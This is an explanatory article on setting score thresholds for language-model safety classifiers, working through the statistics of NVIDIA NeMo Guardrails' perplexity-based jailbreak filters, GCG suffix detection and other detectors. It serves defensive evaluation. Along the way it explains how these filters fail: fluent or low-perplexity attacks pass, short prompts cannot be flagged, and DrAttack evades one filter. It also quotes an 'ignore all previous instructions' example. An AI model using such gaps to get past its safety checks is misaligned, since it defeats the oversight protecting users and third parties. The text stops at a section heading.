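# Choosing a detection threshold for a safety classifier: what the mean and percentiles of its scores can and cannot tell you

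## Scores, thresholds and the two error rates

A safety classifier is a program that reads what people send to a language model, or what the model sends back, and gives each text a numerical score. A high score means the text is likely to be, for example, a request for help with a weapon or a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to make a model produce something it would otherwise refuse. Someone has to pick a threshold, t, and the system then flags every text that scores t or higher. It may refuse a flagged text, pass it to a slower and better check, or queue it for a human reviewer.

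scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a page in the manual of a widely used machine-learning library, compares the two steps to a weather forecast: estimating the chance of rain is one problem, and deciding whether to take an umbrella is another. For a safety classifier, the umbrella decision often means taking t from some summary of test scores, such as their average, a percentile or the highest value seen. How well that works depends on what kind of score it is and on whose scores went into the summary.

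### Three kinds of score

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The model works through the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. If p_i is the probability of the i-th of n tokens, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p_i )

or, in the terms of *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026), a paper on finding traces of attacks in computer logs, the exponential of the average cross-entropy. Three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 give a perplexity of 4, the same as three tokens with a probability of 1/4 each. Ordinary prose scores low. The near-gibberish that some automated attacks attach to a prompt scores very high, and Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, built a filter on that difference. A fluently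 written attack can slip under such a filter. Perplexity also has a floor of 1 and no ceiling, so a single odd string can score thousands.

A trained classifier usually gives a number between 0 and 1, which developers tend to treat as the probability that the input is harmful. In the example that accompanies Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a small model trained on known attacks, a plain greeting scores 0.001 and an order to ignore all previous instructions scores 1.000. OpenAI describes its moderation scores as the model's confidence that a text or image belongs to a given category of harm. Many programs flag at 0.5 by default, but another threshold may work better. In one insurance example from scikit-learn, the threshold that best suited the company's costs was around 0.02.

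A probe works from the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes for every token on the way to its answer. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the simplest version, the linear probe. It multiplies each token's activations x_j by a learned list of weights w, adds up the products, and averages over the n tokens:

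score = (1/n) · Σ w · x_j

The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little to the cost of running it, whereas checking every prompt with a second language model of similar ability could double that cost. The probe's raw output can be any number, including a negative one. Activations can also be scored in other ways. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) uses a prompt's distance from known benign examples minus its distance from known malicious ones.

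By convention, higher means more suspect. Where a quantity runs the other way, a minus sign turns it round.

### Two rates at one threshold

Every threshold produces two rates:

- The detection rate is the number of attacks scoring t or higher, divided by the number of attacks. Other names for it are true positive rate and recall.
- The false positive rate is the number of benign inputs scoring t or higher, divided by the number of benign inputs.

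On a plot of the benign and attack score distributions, the threshold t is a vertical line. The false positive rate is the share of benign scores on or to the right of that line, and the true positive rate is the share of attack scores there. Each rate has its own denominator, so adding a thousand attacks to the test set does not change the false positive rate. The pair of rates at a given t is called the operating point, as in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026). Some papers define a flag as a score strictly above t, which makes a difference only for inputs that score exactly t.

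Take ten benign inputs and ten attacks, with invented scores:

- Benign: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 13, 18
- Attack: 7, 9, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 19, 22, 24

The groups overlap between 7 and 18, so no threshold separates them cleanly. These are the thresholds worth considering:

| Threshold t | Attacks flagged | Detection rate | Benign inputs flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 3 of 10 | 30% | none | 0% |
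| 14 | 6 of 10 | 60% | 18 | 10% |
| 11 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 13, 18 | 20% |
| 9 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 10, 13, 18 | 30% |
| 7 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 8, 10, 13, 18 | 40% |

Lowering t from 19 to 14 doubles the number of attacks caught and adds one false alarm. Lowering it from 9 to 7 also adds one false alarm but catches only one more attack. A threshold of 7 already catches every attack, so going lower adds only false alarms, while going above 19 only loses detections. Some thresholds in between are bad choices, such as 18, which catches the same three attacks as 19 but also flags a benign input.

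Plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible t gives the ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic, a name left over from wartime radar). For the toy data it is a staircase:

```
detection rate
 1.0                 o-----------------------o
 0.9             o---o
 0.8         o---o
 0.7         |
 0.6     o---o
 0.5     |
 0.4     |
 0.3 o---o
 0.2 |
 0.1 |
 0.0 o
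     0   .1  .2  .3  .4  .5  .6  .7  .8  .9  1
     false positive rate
```

The curve starts at the bottom left, where t is so high that the system flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. As t falls, the curve moves up a step for each attack score t passes and right a step for each benign score. If a classifier scored at random, its curve would roughly follow the diagonal.

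The area under the curve, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores above a randomly chosen benign input, with ties counting half, as in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026). In the toy data, the attack scores higher in 86 of the 100 possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.86. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can be high even when the classifier detects attacks poorly at the threshold a developer uses.

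Judging a detector takes both error rates, because flagging everything or flagging nothing reduces one of them to zero. Some products on the market come close to these extremes. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compared two detectors for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will process. Both detectors were small text classifiers fine-tuned from the same base model. Deepset's caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of benign inputs. ProtectAI's flagged only 4.2% of benign inputs, but it caught none of the openly harmful requests and only 8% of the injections hidden in outside material.

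### Averages, percentiles and one very large score

The mean of the benign toy scores is 7 and the mean of the attack scores is 15. The median, or 50th percentile, is the value with half the scores below it. It is 5.5 for the benign inputs and 14.5 for the attacks, using the usual midpoint between the two middle scores. Similarly, the 90th percentile is the score with 90% of the scores below it, which is 18 for the benign inputs. Software packages interpolate between neighbouring scores in slightly different ways, which can matter with ten scores but hardly matters with thousands.

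Now suppose the top attack had scored 1,024 instead of 24, and nothing else had changed.

| | Top attack at 24 | Top attack at 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean attack score | 15 | 115 |
| Median attack score | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| 10th percentile of attacks | 9 | 9 |
| 90th percentile of attacks | 24 | 1,024 |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Detection rate with t at the mean attack score | 50% | 10% |
| False positive rate with t at the mean attack score | 10% | 0% |

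The classifier ranks the twenty inputs as before, so the ROC curve is unchanged. But a developer who sets the threshold at the mean attack score now catches only one of the ten attacks instead of five, because a single input raised the mean above the other nine scores. The median and the 10th percentile did not change, but the 90th percentile did, because in a sample of ten it is the largest score. A percentile resists outliers only when enough scores lie beyond it.

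Scores that behave like this are heavy-tailed, meaning that their rare extreme values are large or frequent enough to pull the mean far from the typical value. The statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of a sample from the Cauchy distribution, which is symmetric and has very heavy tails. The sample has a median of −0.016 and a mean of 3.70, with extremes near −29,000 and 89,000. The sample mean of a Cauchy distribution does not converge to a fixed value, however large the sample.

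How heavy the tail is depends partly on the units. Perplexity is an exponential, and taking its logarithm brings extreme scores closer to the rest. The filter that Jain and colleagues tested uses the logarithm for its threshold. For the toy attacks, averaging the logarithms and converting back gives a threshold of 14.0 before the change and 20.4 after it. The second threshold still catches two attacks, where the plain mean caught one. A threshold at the mean therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Taking logarithms keeps the scores in order, so a threshold at one of the observed scores has the same inputs above it on either scale.

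### What a percentile fixes and what it leaves open

Suppose a developer wants to flag no more than a share a of benign inputs. The standard recipe is to score a set of benign inputs, called the calibration set, and put t at the (1 − a) percentile of those scores. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write it as

t = Q₁₋ₐ( scores of the benign calibration set )

where Q stands for the quantile, another word for percentile, and they use it with a at 5% and at 1%. The false positive rate on the calibration set then equals a by construction, apart from rounding and ties. (If many benign inputs share the same score, no threshold can split them.) On other benign inputs the rate may come out differently, so Tehabsim and colleagues measure it again on a separate set.

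The recipe does not constrain the detection rate, because it uses no attack scores. With a at 10%, the toy threshold is 18 and the detection rate is 30%. Adding 20 to every attack score raises the detection rate to 100% without changing the threshold or the false positive rate. Halving every attack score instead lowers the detection rate to zero.

Setting the threshold t at a percentile of the attack scores instead fixes the detection rate but does not constrain the false positive rate. In the toy example, the 10th percentile of the attack scores is 9, so setting t to 9 catches 90% of the attacks regardless of the benign scores. The false positive rate is 30%, but doubling every benign score would raise it to 60% without changing the threshold.

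The mean score does not determine either error rate. A threshold at the mean attack score catches half the attacks if the mean equals the median, and few developers would aim for only half. If the attack scores have a long upper tail, the threshold usually catches fewer. The exact share depends on the tail, so the developer has to calculate it from the individual scores.

### Who pays for each error

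A false positive first affects someone who did nothing wrong. Jain and colleagues set the threshold for their perplexity filter at the highest perplexity in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, without using any benign scores. The filter flagged about one in ten ordinary instructions on average. For the version that checks a prompt ten tokens at a time, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 16%, depending on which language model computed the perplexity. They judged that refusing one in ten benign queries would be untenable.

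These errors also affect some users more than others. In cybersecurity, as Kramár and colleagues point out, harmful prompts look very much like common and valuable requests from people defending their own systems, and those people get the refusals. False positives also take up the time of the developer's reviewers. Benign inputs far outnumber attacks in most traffic, so even a small false positive rate can produce a long review queue.

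A missed attack mostly harms people who never sent a prompt, such as the owners of a computer that someone breaks into or the victims of a weapon. Missed attacks are also harder for the developer to notice than mistaken refusals, because a user whose harmless question was refused can complain, while a missed attack may leave no sign in the developer's records that it was an attack.

Which error matters more depends on the application. In scikit-learn's example, doctors screening for tumours accept many false alarms because missing a cancer is far worse than doing another test. For a safety classifier, the answer depends largely on what happens to flagged inputs. OpenAI advises developers to treat its moderation scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocks, and Jain and colleagues thought even their heavy-handed filter might be useful if it sent prompts on to other defences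 instead of discarding them. With the toy scores, a developer who can run a second check on everything flagged might accept a threshold of 7, which catches every attack but means rechecking four benign inputs in ten. A developer who refuses flagged inputs outright and tolerates no false alarms needs a threshold of 19, which misses seven attacks in ten.

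## A threshold at the mean attack score: NVIDIA's length-per-perplexity filter

NeMo Guardrails is an open library from NVIDIA with checks that developers can run on the text going into and out of a language model. One input check asks a language model whether the prompt is safe, which gets expensive if it runs on every prompt. As a cheaper and faster alternative, NVIDIA's *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* offers two formulas based on perplexity. One of them, length per perplexity, has a default threshold equal to the mean score of a collection of known jailbreaks. (The other looks only at the beginning and end of a prompt, and its threshold comes from an extreme value.)

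### How the filter scores a prompt

The formula is

score = length of the prompt / perplexity of the prompt

and the library treats anything above 89.79 as a jailbreak attempt, according to NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the reference page for the filter. The perplexity comes from gpt2-large, a language model from 2019. In the code, which NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.jailbreak_detection.heuristics.checks* documents, the function receives the prompt as a Python string, so its length is the number of characters. A prompt of 2,000 characters with a perplexity of 20 scores 100 and the library flags it. An equally fluent prompt of 500 characters scores 25 and passes.

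To score high, a text must therefore be long and easy for GPT-2 to predict. The same reference page describes jailbreaks as typically having higher perplexity, which lowers this score, but many of the jailbreaks that people share online are long scripts in ordinary language, which can score high. The filter is poorly suited to gibberish, because the stranger the text, the lower its score. NVIDIA's tutorial demonstrates the two formulas on a message of under 200 characters that ends in gibberish, and the library blocks it. The other formula must have caught it, because a message that short would need a perplexity below about 2.2 to pass the length-per-perplexity threshold of 89.79.

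Perplexity is never below 1, so a prompt's score cannot exceed its length in characters. The filter therefore cannot flag a prompt shorter than 90 characters, regardless of its content.

NVIDIA took the jailbreaks from several datasets, including AdvBench (harmful requests), ToxicChat (chatbot prompts labeled for toxicity and jailbreaking), and JailbreakChat (jailbreaks collected from the internet). The non-jailbreaks came from the same datasets, plus 1,000 examples from Dolly-15k, a set of ordinary instructions. NVIDIA does not give the number of prompts from each source. ToxicChat can't have supplied many jailbreaks, because its labels mark 226 of its 10,164 entries as jailbreaks, and Galinkin and Sablotny (2024), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, found slightly fewer when they went through it.

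### Why the average catches fewer than a third

These are the scores that NVIDIA published:

| | Jailbreaks | Non-jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 89.79 | 27.11 |
| Minimum | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 25th percentile | 12.90 | 0.46 |
| Median | 47.32 | 2.40 |
| 75th percentile | 116.94 | 18.78 |
| Maximum | 1,380.55 | 3,418.62 |

With the threshold at 89.79, the filter detects 31.19% of the jailbreaks, at a false positive rate of 7.44%.

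The detection rate is so low because the mean jailbreak score is nearly twice the median. Half the jailbreaks score below 47.32, and a threshold at 89.79 misses all of those and many more. The top quarter pulls the mean up. Even if every jailbreak in the lowest quarter scored 12.90, every one in the second quarter 47.32, and every one in the third 116.94, the highest values consistent with the table, those three quarters would contribute only 44.29 to the mean. The top quarter must contribute at least 45.50, so its average is at least 182.

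The benign scores are even more skewed. Their mean, 27.11, is above their 75th percentile, so more than three quarters of the benign prompts score below average. By the same arithmetic, the top quarter accounts for at least 80% of the benign mean. The typical benign prompt scores about 2, while a minority score as high as the jailbreaks or higher. A developer who knew only the two means, 89.79 and 27.11, might wrongly picture a comfortable gap between the two groups.

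The highest score in the collection, 3,418.62, belongs to a benign prompt. The highest jailbreak score is 1,380.55, so any threshold low enough to catch a jailbreak also flags that benign prompt. This filter therefore can't detect any jailbreaks with a false positive rate of zero. Catching every jailbreak would take a threshold of 0.03, which flags at least three quarters of the benign prompts.

### Other thresholds, from the quartiles alone

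NVIDIA gives the two rates only for the default, and notes that a higher threshold means fewer detections and fewer false positives. The quartiles make it possible to say how many. A threshold at the 75th percentile of the benign scores has a false positive rate of 25%, and since 18.78 lies between the first quartile and the median of the jailbreaks, it catches between 50% and 75% of them. The same reasoning works for the other quartiles:

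| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.40 | 75% to 100% | 50% |
| 12.90 | 75% | 25% to 50% |
| 18.78 | 50% to 75% | 25% |
| 47.32 | 50% | 7.44% to 25% |
| 89.79 (default) | 31.19% | 7.44% |
| 116.94 | 25% | at most 7.44% |

Catching three quarters of the jailbreaks means flagging at least a quarter of the benign prompts. A developer who can accept false positives on 5% of benign prompts needs a threshold above the default of 89.79, which flags 7.44% of them, and so cannot catch more than 31.19% of the jailbreaks. The table doesn't show how many such a threshold would catch, because it gives no values between the 75th percentile and the maximum. A filter that refuses prompts needs its threshold in that part of the benign distribution, so the 95th and 99th percentiles of the benign scores would have been more useful to this developer than the two means.

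### The lognormal case

If the scores follow a known distribution, we can calculate what fraction of attacks a threshold at the mean misses. The lognormal is a natural one to try here. Scores are lognormal when their logarithms are normally distributed. The logarithm of this score is the logarithm of the length minus the average cross-entropy, and both of those could be roughly normal.

Let the logarithms have mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

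median = exp(μ)

mean = exp(μ + σ²/2)

A score lies below the mean when its logarithm lies below μ + σ²/2, which is σ/2 standard deviations above μ. The mean is therefore at percentile Φ(σ/2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. A threshold at the mean attack score catches the remaining 1 − Φ(σ/2) of attacks, which is 40% when σ is 0.5, 31% when σ is 1, 16% when σ is 2 and 7% when σ is 3. This share does not depend on μ, so making every attack score ten times larger would not change it.

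Dividing the two formulas gives σ from the published figures:

σ = √( 2 · ln(mean / median) )

For the jailbreaks, σ is √(2 · ln 1.90), or 1.13, which gives a predicted detection rate of 28.6%, against an actual rate of 31.19%. For the benign prompts, σ is 2.20, and the predicted false positive rate at a threshold of 89.79 is 5.0%, against an actual rate of 7.44%. These are decent predictions from four numbers, though the second underestimates the false positives by about a third.

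The fit is worse away from the threshold. If scores are lognormal, the 75th percentile divided by the median should equal the median divided by the 25th percentile. For the jailbreaks the two ratios are 2.5 and 3.7, and for the benign prompts 7.8 and 5.2. Estimating σ from the quartiles, as ln(75th percentile / 25th percentile) / 1.349, gives 1.63 and 2.75, and quite different errors:

| | Published | Lognormal, σ from mean and median | Lognormal, σ from quartiles |
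|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate at 89.79 | 31.19% | 28.6% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate at 89.79 | 7.44% | 5.0% | 9.4% |
| Jailbreaks, 25th percentile | 12.90 | 22.1 | 15.7 |
| Non-jailbreaks, 75th percentile | 18.78 | 10.6 | 15.3 |
| Jailbreaks, mean | 89.79 | 89.79 | 180 |
| Non-jailbreaks, mean | 27.11 | 27.11 | 105 |

The second fit comes closer to the middle of each distribution but predicts far more very high scores than there were, so it puts the benign mean at nearly four times its real value. One lognormal cannot match both the middle and the tail, probably because each column pools several kinds of prompt. Short harmful requests and long role-play scripts could both count as jailbreaks, for example, and their scores would form two clusters with different centres. The formula helps explain where a figure like 31% comes from, but it is better to set a threshold from the scores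 themselves, which whoever computed the mean already had.

### The same fraction upside down

As with the toy scores, if we replace the scores with their logarithms, or with any other strictly increasing function of them, a percentile threshold still flags the same prompts, but a threshold at the mean may not. NVIDIA's filter is a clear example.

Suppose the library had divided perplexity by length instead of length by perplexity, with a minus sign in front to keep higher meaning more suspect. The ranking of prompts would be exactly the same. But now put the threshold at the jailbreaks' mean on this new scale. Ignoring the minus sign, the quartiles imply that the mean is at least

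(1/12.90 + 1/47.32 + 1/116.94 + 1/1380.55) / 4 = 0.027

which corresponds to a threshold of at most 37.1 on the original scale. That is below the jailbreak median, so the filter would catch at least half of the jailbreaks instead of 31%, with more false positives as well. Averaging logarithms gives a threshold somewhere between the two, and for perfectly lognormal scores it would be the median. All three versions follow the rule "use the mean jailbreak score". Which detection rate comes out depends on how somebody happened to write the fraction.

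The choice of scale can change whether scores count as heavy-tailed. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, had four language models continue 30,000 prompts each and scored the results with Detoxify, a toxicity classifier whose output lies between 0 and 1. Zhou then estimated the tail index, which is positive for a heavy tail and about zero for one that decays exponentially. The estimates ranged from 0.9 to 1.2 for the raw scores, and from −0.18 to about 0 after Zhou converted each score s to its log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)). Zhou concluded that the tails were light and that scores piling up near 1 had distorted the first estimates.

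The mean of the raw scores still depended mostly on a few completions. In a pilot run of 2,000 prompts, the mean toxicity was 0.0027, while the worst tenth averaged 0.0206 and made up about three quarters of the total. This problem can affect a score capped at 1 as well as an unbounded ratio.

Percentiles also help when scores are distributed differently across groups of inputs. *CCNet* (2019), a system for extracting good text from web pages, sorted documents in many languages by perplexity. The perplexities were more spread out in some languages than in others, probably because the language models were trained on very different amounts of text. A single cut-off would have treated the languages unequally, so *CCNet* used separate cut-offs that split each language's documents into three equal parts. NVIDIA's filter uses one threshold for all inputs. It is meant only for English, and NVIDIA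 warns of significantly more false positives on other languages and on code. Setting a separate threshold for each group, at a percentile of its benign scores, would reduce those false positives, but it would not ensure that the filter still caught jailbreaks in, say, Polish.

### Mean plus three standard deviations

Some developers start from the mean benign score and add a margin, often three standard deviations. The habit comes from outlier detection in research data. *Detecting outliers* (Leys, Ley and colleagues, 2013) described it as still common there and argued against it, because a few extreme values inflate both the mean and the standard deviation.

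If benign scores are Gaussian, the rule leaves 0.135% of them above the threshold, about one in 740. Without that assumption, the most one can say comes from Cantelli's inequality. For any distribution with a finite standard deviation, the share of scores at least k standard deviations above the mean is at most

1 / (1 + k²)

which is 10% for k = 3. That is 74 times the Gaussian figure, and real scores can reach it. Take 100 benign prompts, of which 90 score 0 and ten score 10. The mean is 1, the standard deviation is 3, and a threshold three standard deviations above the mean is exactly 10, so it flags all ten. To guarantee a false positive rate of 1% whatever the distribution, a developer would need almost ten standard deviations, and by then there may be no attacks left above the threshold.

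NVIDIA does not publish the standard deviation of its benign scores, but the mean and quartiles imply that it is at least 34. The three-standard-deviation rule would therefore put the threshold at 130 or more and catch at most a quarter of the jailbreaks. It would probably catch far fewer. The lognormal with σ = 2.20 has a standard deviation of about 305, which puts the threshold near 940. If that fit holds at scores that high, the filter would flag 0.3% of benign prompts and 0.4% of jailbreaks, which is hardly better than picking prompts at random.

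Leys and colleagues recommend replacing the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the scores from their own median. Outliers have little effect on it, but the rule still fails here. Half the benign prompts score between 0 and 2.40, so at least half lie within 2.40 of the median, and the median absolute deviation is at most 2.40. It is usually multiplied by 1.48 to match the standard deviation for Gaussian data. Even then, a threshold three deviations above the median is at most 13.1, which is below the benign 75th percentile, so the filter would flag more than a quarter of benign prompts. When scores are this skewed, a robust measure of the typical spread gives little idea of how far the upper tail reaches.

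### What the mean is good for

The mean is a fair summary when scores are roughly symmetric and have light tails. It is then close to the median, and if the scores are Gaussian, the mean and standard deviation determine every percentile. In a later case, where probes stay frozen while the underlying model changes, the scores are close enough to Gaussian for this calculation to work well. The mean is also the right statistic for totals. If a reviewer spends four minutes on average per flagged prompt, 500 prompts take about 2,000 minutes, which can't be calculated from the median time.

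If no score can be negative, the mean limits how many scores can be high, even when the scores are badly skewed. By Markov's inequality, the share of scores at or above t is at most the mean divided by t. The benign mean is 27.11, so the false positive rate at a threshold of 89.79 can be no higher than about 30%. That limit is about four times the actual rate. Guaranteeing a rate of 1% this way would take a threshold of 2,711, nearly twice the highest jailbreak score.

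Comparing the mean with the median is a quick way to check whether scores are skewed, and NVIDIA's table gives both. The ratio of mean to median is 1.9 for the jailbreaks and 11 for the benign prompts, which is enough to reject any threshold rule that assumes symmetric scores. NVIDIA also reports both error rates for the default threshold, so readers don't have to assume that the filter catches half of all jailbreaks.

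### Tuning the default

A user first needs to find out whether 7.44% is close to the false positive rate on their own traffic. NVIDIA's staff read through the false positives and found a number of mislabelled examples and many system-like prompts, which resemble the standing instructions a developer gives a model. They consider the filter generally safe for simple question answering and for answers based on retrieved documents. The length limit supports this view. A help desk whose customers type one-line questions may see almost no false positives, while a service where people paste in long, fluent documents could see far more than 7.44%.

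Scoring a sample of the service's own benign prompts answers the question. *UniGuardian* (2025), a paper on detecting prompt injection and other attacks, proposes setting its detector's threshold at a percentile of such scores. Tehabsim and colleagues point out that some detectors' scores also depend on a bank of reference examples, so changing the bank can shift the threshold too. NVIDIA's filter has no such bank, so as long as gpt2-large stays the same, a prompt's score doesn't change, and the score at a given percentile depends only on which benign prompts are chosen.

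The user then needs attack scores, preferably separated by type of attack, to see what the new threshold catches. Adding an equal number of gibberish attacks, with scores near zero, to NVIDIA's jailbreaks would halve the mean attack score to about 45. A threshold at that mean would flag more benign prompts and still miss all the added attacks.

Pooled rates can hide large differences between sources as well. NeMo Guardrails also offers a trained jailbreak detector, which Galinkin and Sablotny tested on several collections. It caught 96% of the jailbreaks in JailbreakHub, which come from Reddit, Discord and similar places, but only 19% of those in ToxicChat, with false positive rates under 0.5% on both. Most of the detector's training examples came from the same research group as JailbreakHub, which may have helped it on that collection. NVIDIA's model card for the detector, *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect*,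 lists only the JailbreakHub result.

For a developer who refuses flagged prompts outright, the default length-per-perplexity threshold already flags rather many benign prompts, but raising it past 116.94 makes the filter miss at least three in four jailbreaks. A developer who sends flagged prompts to the slower language-model check could instead lower the threshold to 18.78. On traffic like NVIDIA's collection, the slower check would then run on only a quarter of benign prompts, but between a quarter and a half of jailbreaks would bypass it.

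## Thresholds at the edge of a small sample: 50 suffix attacks and 2,000 benign prompts

The other perplexity check in NeMo Guardrails looks for near-gibberish attached to the start or end of a request. For prompts of more than 20 words, it computes the perplexity of the beginning and the end separately, again with gpt2-large, and flags the prompt if either is above 1,845.65. To set this threshold, NVIDIA scored 50 prompts made with GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an automated method for producing such strings, and took the second-lowest perplexity. NVIDIA reports that the threshold detects 49 of the 50 attacks and flags 0.04% of the non-jailbreaks, the same ones it used for length per perplexity.

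The 0.04% is a measurement, but the 49 of 50 follows from how the threshold was chosen. Setting a threshold at the second-lowest of 50 scores leaves exactly one score below it, so the count would be 49 even if the scores were random numbers. A developer needs to know how many new suffix attacks would get through, and this count doesn't measure that.

### Two gaps out of 51

Suppose 5% of all GCG prompts score below some value c. If we draw 50 GCG prompts at random, their second-lowest score is above c only when at most one of the 50 falls below c. The chance of that is

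0.95⁵⁰ + 50 · 0.05 · 0.95⁴⁹ = 28%

So if many developers repeated NVIDIA's procedure, each with 50 fresh GCG prompts, 28% of them would end up with a threshold that misses more than 5% of such attacks. The same calculation works for any miss rate p:

P(miss rate > p) = (1 − p)⁵⁰ + 50 · p · (1 − p)⁴⁹

| Miss rate on new GCG prompts | Chance that the true rate is higher |
|---|---|
| 1% | 91% |
| 2% | 74% |
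| 5% | 28% |
| 9.1% | 5% |

This is the Beta(2, 49) distribution. In general, if the threshold is the r-th lowest of n attack scores (the r-th order statistic), the miss rate follows a Beta(r, n + 1 − r) distribution, whose mean is r / (n + 1). Here, the 50 scores divide the distribution into 51 gaps, each of which holds 1/51 of all attacks on average, and two of the gaps lie below the second-lowest score. The mean miss rate is therefore 2/51, or 3.9%, about twice the 2% estimated from catching 49 of 50. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 9.1%.

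None of this depends on the shape of the distribution, as long as ties are rare. Moving the threshold down to the lowest score would reduce the average miss rate to 2.0% and the upper bound to 5.8%, but would probably produce more false positives.

The formula requires the 50 prompts to be independent draws from the attacks the filter will face, and attacks that come in batches may not be independent. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated 20 GCG suffixes for each of 67 harmful requests. If suffixes for the same request tend to score alike, those 1,340 prompts provide less information than 1,340 unrelated ones would, and at worst only as much as 67.

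### The perplexity filters of 2023

Jain and colleagues took a perplexity threshold from an extreme value before NVIDIA did. They used the highest score among n harmful requests, and a new request of the same kind has a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding it. An order statistic such as this maximum gives an error rate only for inputs like those in the sample. Their filter still flagged about one in ten ordinary instructions, because those have a different distribution of perplexities.

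Alon and Kamfonas examined false positives more closely and found them to be the main difficulty. They used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of about 175,000 benign prompts from seven sources. Nearly 90% of their GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and all the relevant ones were above 200, but some benign prompts had perplexities ten times as high as the attacks. Many of these benign prompts were single words or short phrases, often with code, mathematics, misspellings or words from other languages.

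They judged each filter by its F2 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks) and gives recall more weight. A threshold of 1,000 on perplexity alone, almost exactly the best by this measure, scored 87.2%. A small classifier that used both perplexity and the number of tokens scored higher, at 94.2%, because the suffix attacks were long and the benign prompts with the highest perplexity were short. NVIDIA's 20-word minimum also uses length, but more crudely, and it probably accounts for much of the low false positive rate.

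That 0.04% rate is uncertain. If NVIDIA's non-jailbreaks included nearly all of ToxicChat plus the Dolly examples, there were about 11,000 of them and about four were flagged, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.01% to 0.09%. Even 0.09% is low for a filter that refuses prompts, so this filter is much better than length per perplexity on text like NVIDIA's collection, as long as the attacks are gibberish.

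Catching 49 of 50 suffix attacks is no evidence that the threshold would catch fluent attacks. Alon and Kamfonas also had 79 jailbreaks written by people, with perplexities like those of regular text, and their classifier missed all 23 in the test set. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a similar result for a threshold chosen to give a set false positive rate on benign emails. That threshold worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings but poorly against one that produces readable text.

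Some automated attacks hardly raise perplexity either. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), the BEAST attack raised the maximum perplexity within the text in only 2 of 21 examples, and the average perplexity in 9. Perplexity varied so much between examples that any single threshold would have produced many false positives or many misses. When Jain and colleagues tested attacks tuned to keep perplexity low, almost all passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the version that checks ten tokens at a time.

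### No false positives among 2,000 prompts

Other developers set the threshold at the edge of the benign scores. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a small filter that turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. A classifier trained on these embeddings then estimates the probability that the prompt is harmful. At the default threshold of 0.25, the filter caught all 60 GCG prompts and all 100 harmful requests encoded as Base64 text, but none of 60 prompts from DrAttack, which hides a request inside a harmless-looking structure.

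Ahmed and colleagues therefore recommend a threshold of 0.03 where such attacks are likely. They give these scores for 2,000 benign prompts:

| | Benign score |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.0003 |
| Mean | 0.0021 |
| 99th percentile | 0.0087 |
| Maximum | 0.027 |

At 0.03, the filter catches all 60 DrAttack prompts and flags none of the benign ones. But no false positives among 2,000 prompts does not mean a false positive rate of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no flags among n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives a clean result at least 5% of the time solves

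(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and for small p the solution is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or 3.0/n. This is the rule of three: after no events in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. For 2,000 prompts the bound is 0.15%, or one in 667. A service with a million benign prompts a day could have up to 1,500 false positives a day and still be consistent with this test.

Choosing 0.03 after looking at the benign scores does not invalidate the bound, provided the threshold is at or above the highest of them. The share of all benign prompts that score above the highest of n sampled scores follows a Beta(1, n) distribution, whose 95% upper bound is also about 3/n. A higher threshold cannot flag more prompts, so the bound still applies.

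The rule also works for missed attacks. Catching 60 of 60 DrAttack prompts is consistent with a miss rate of up to 5%. The rule assumes that the prompts are independent, and some of the other attacks in the Reflex-Guard test set are far from independent. One group of 800 consists of 100 harmful instructions and reworded versions of them. Catching all 800 would bound the miss rate at about 0.4% if the prompts were independent, but if all versions of an instruction score alike, the bound is 3%.

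More seriously, the benign scores conflict with other results in the same paper. At the default threshold of 0.25, Ahmed and colleagues report a precision of 95.2%, a recall of 95.9% and an accuracy of 95.4% on a test set with 2,568 harmful and 2,000 benign prompts. Those figures imply that the filter flagged between about 105 and 125 benign prompts. Each of those prompts must have scored at least 0.25, so the highest benign score cannot have been 0.027. Even if the filter flagged only 105, the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.03 would be at least 5%, more than thirty times the bound from the rule of three.

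The reported DrAttack scores are also inconsistent. The paper puts most of them between 0.019 and 0.023, which would be below the recommended threshold, but gives their mean as 0.05. The claim of no false positives at 0.03 needs a new test before anyone relies on it. These checks take a few minutes and are possible only because the paper reports several summaries of the same scores.

### One average for three attack families

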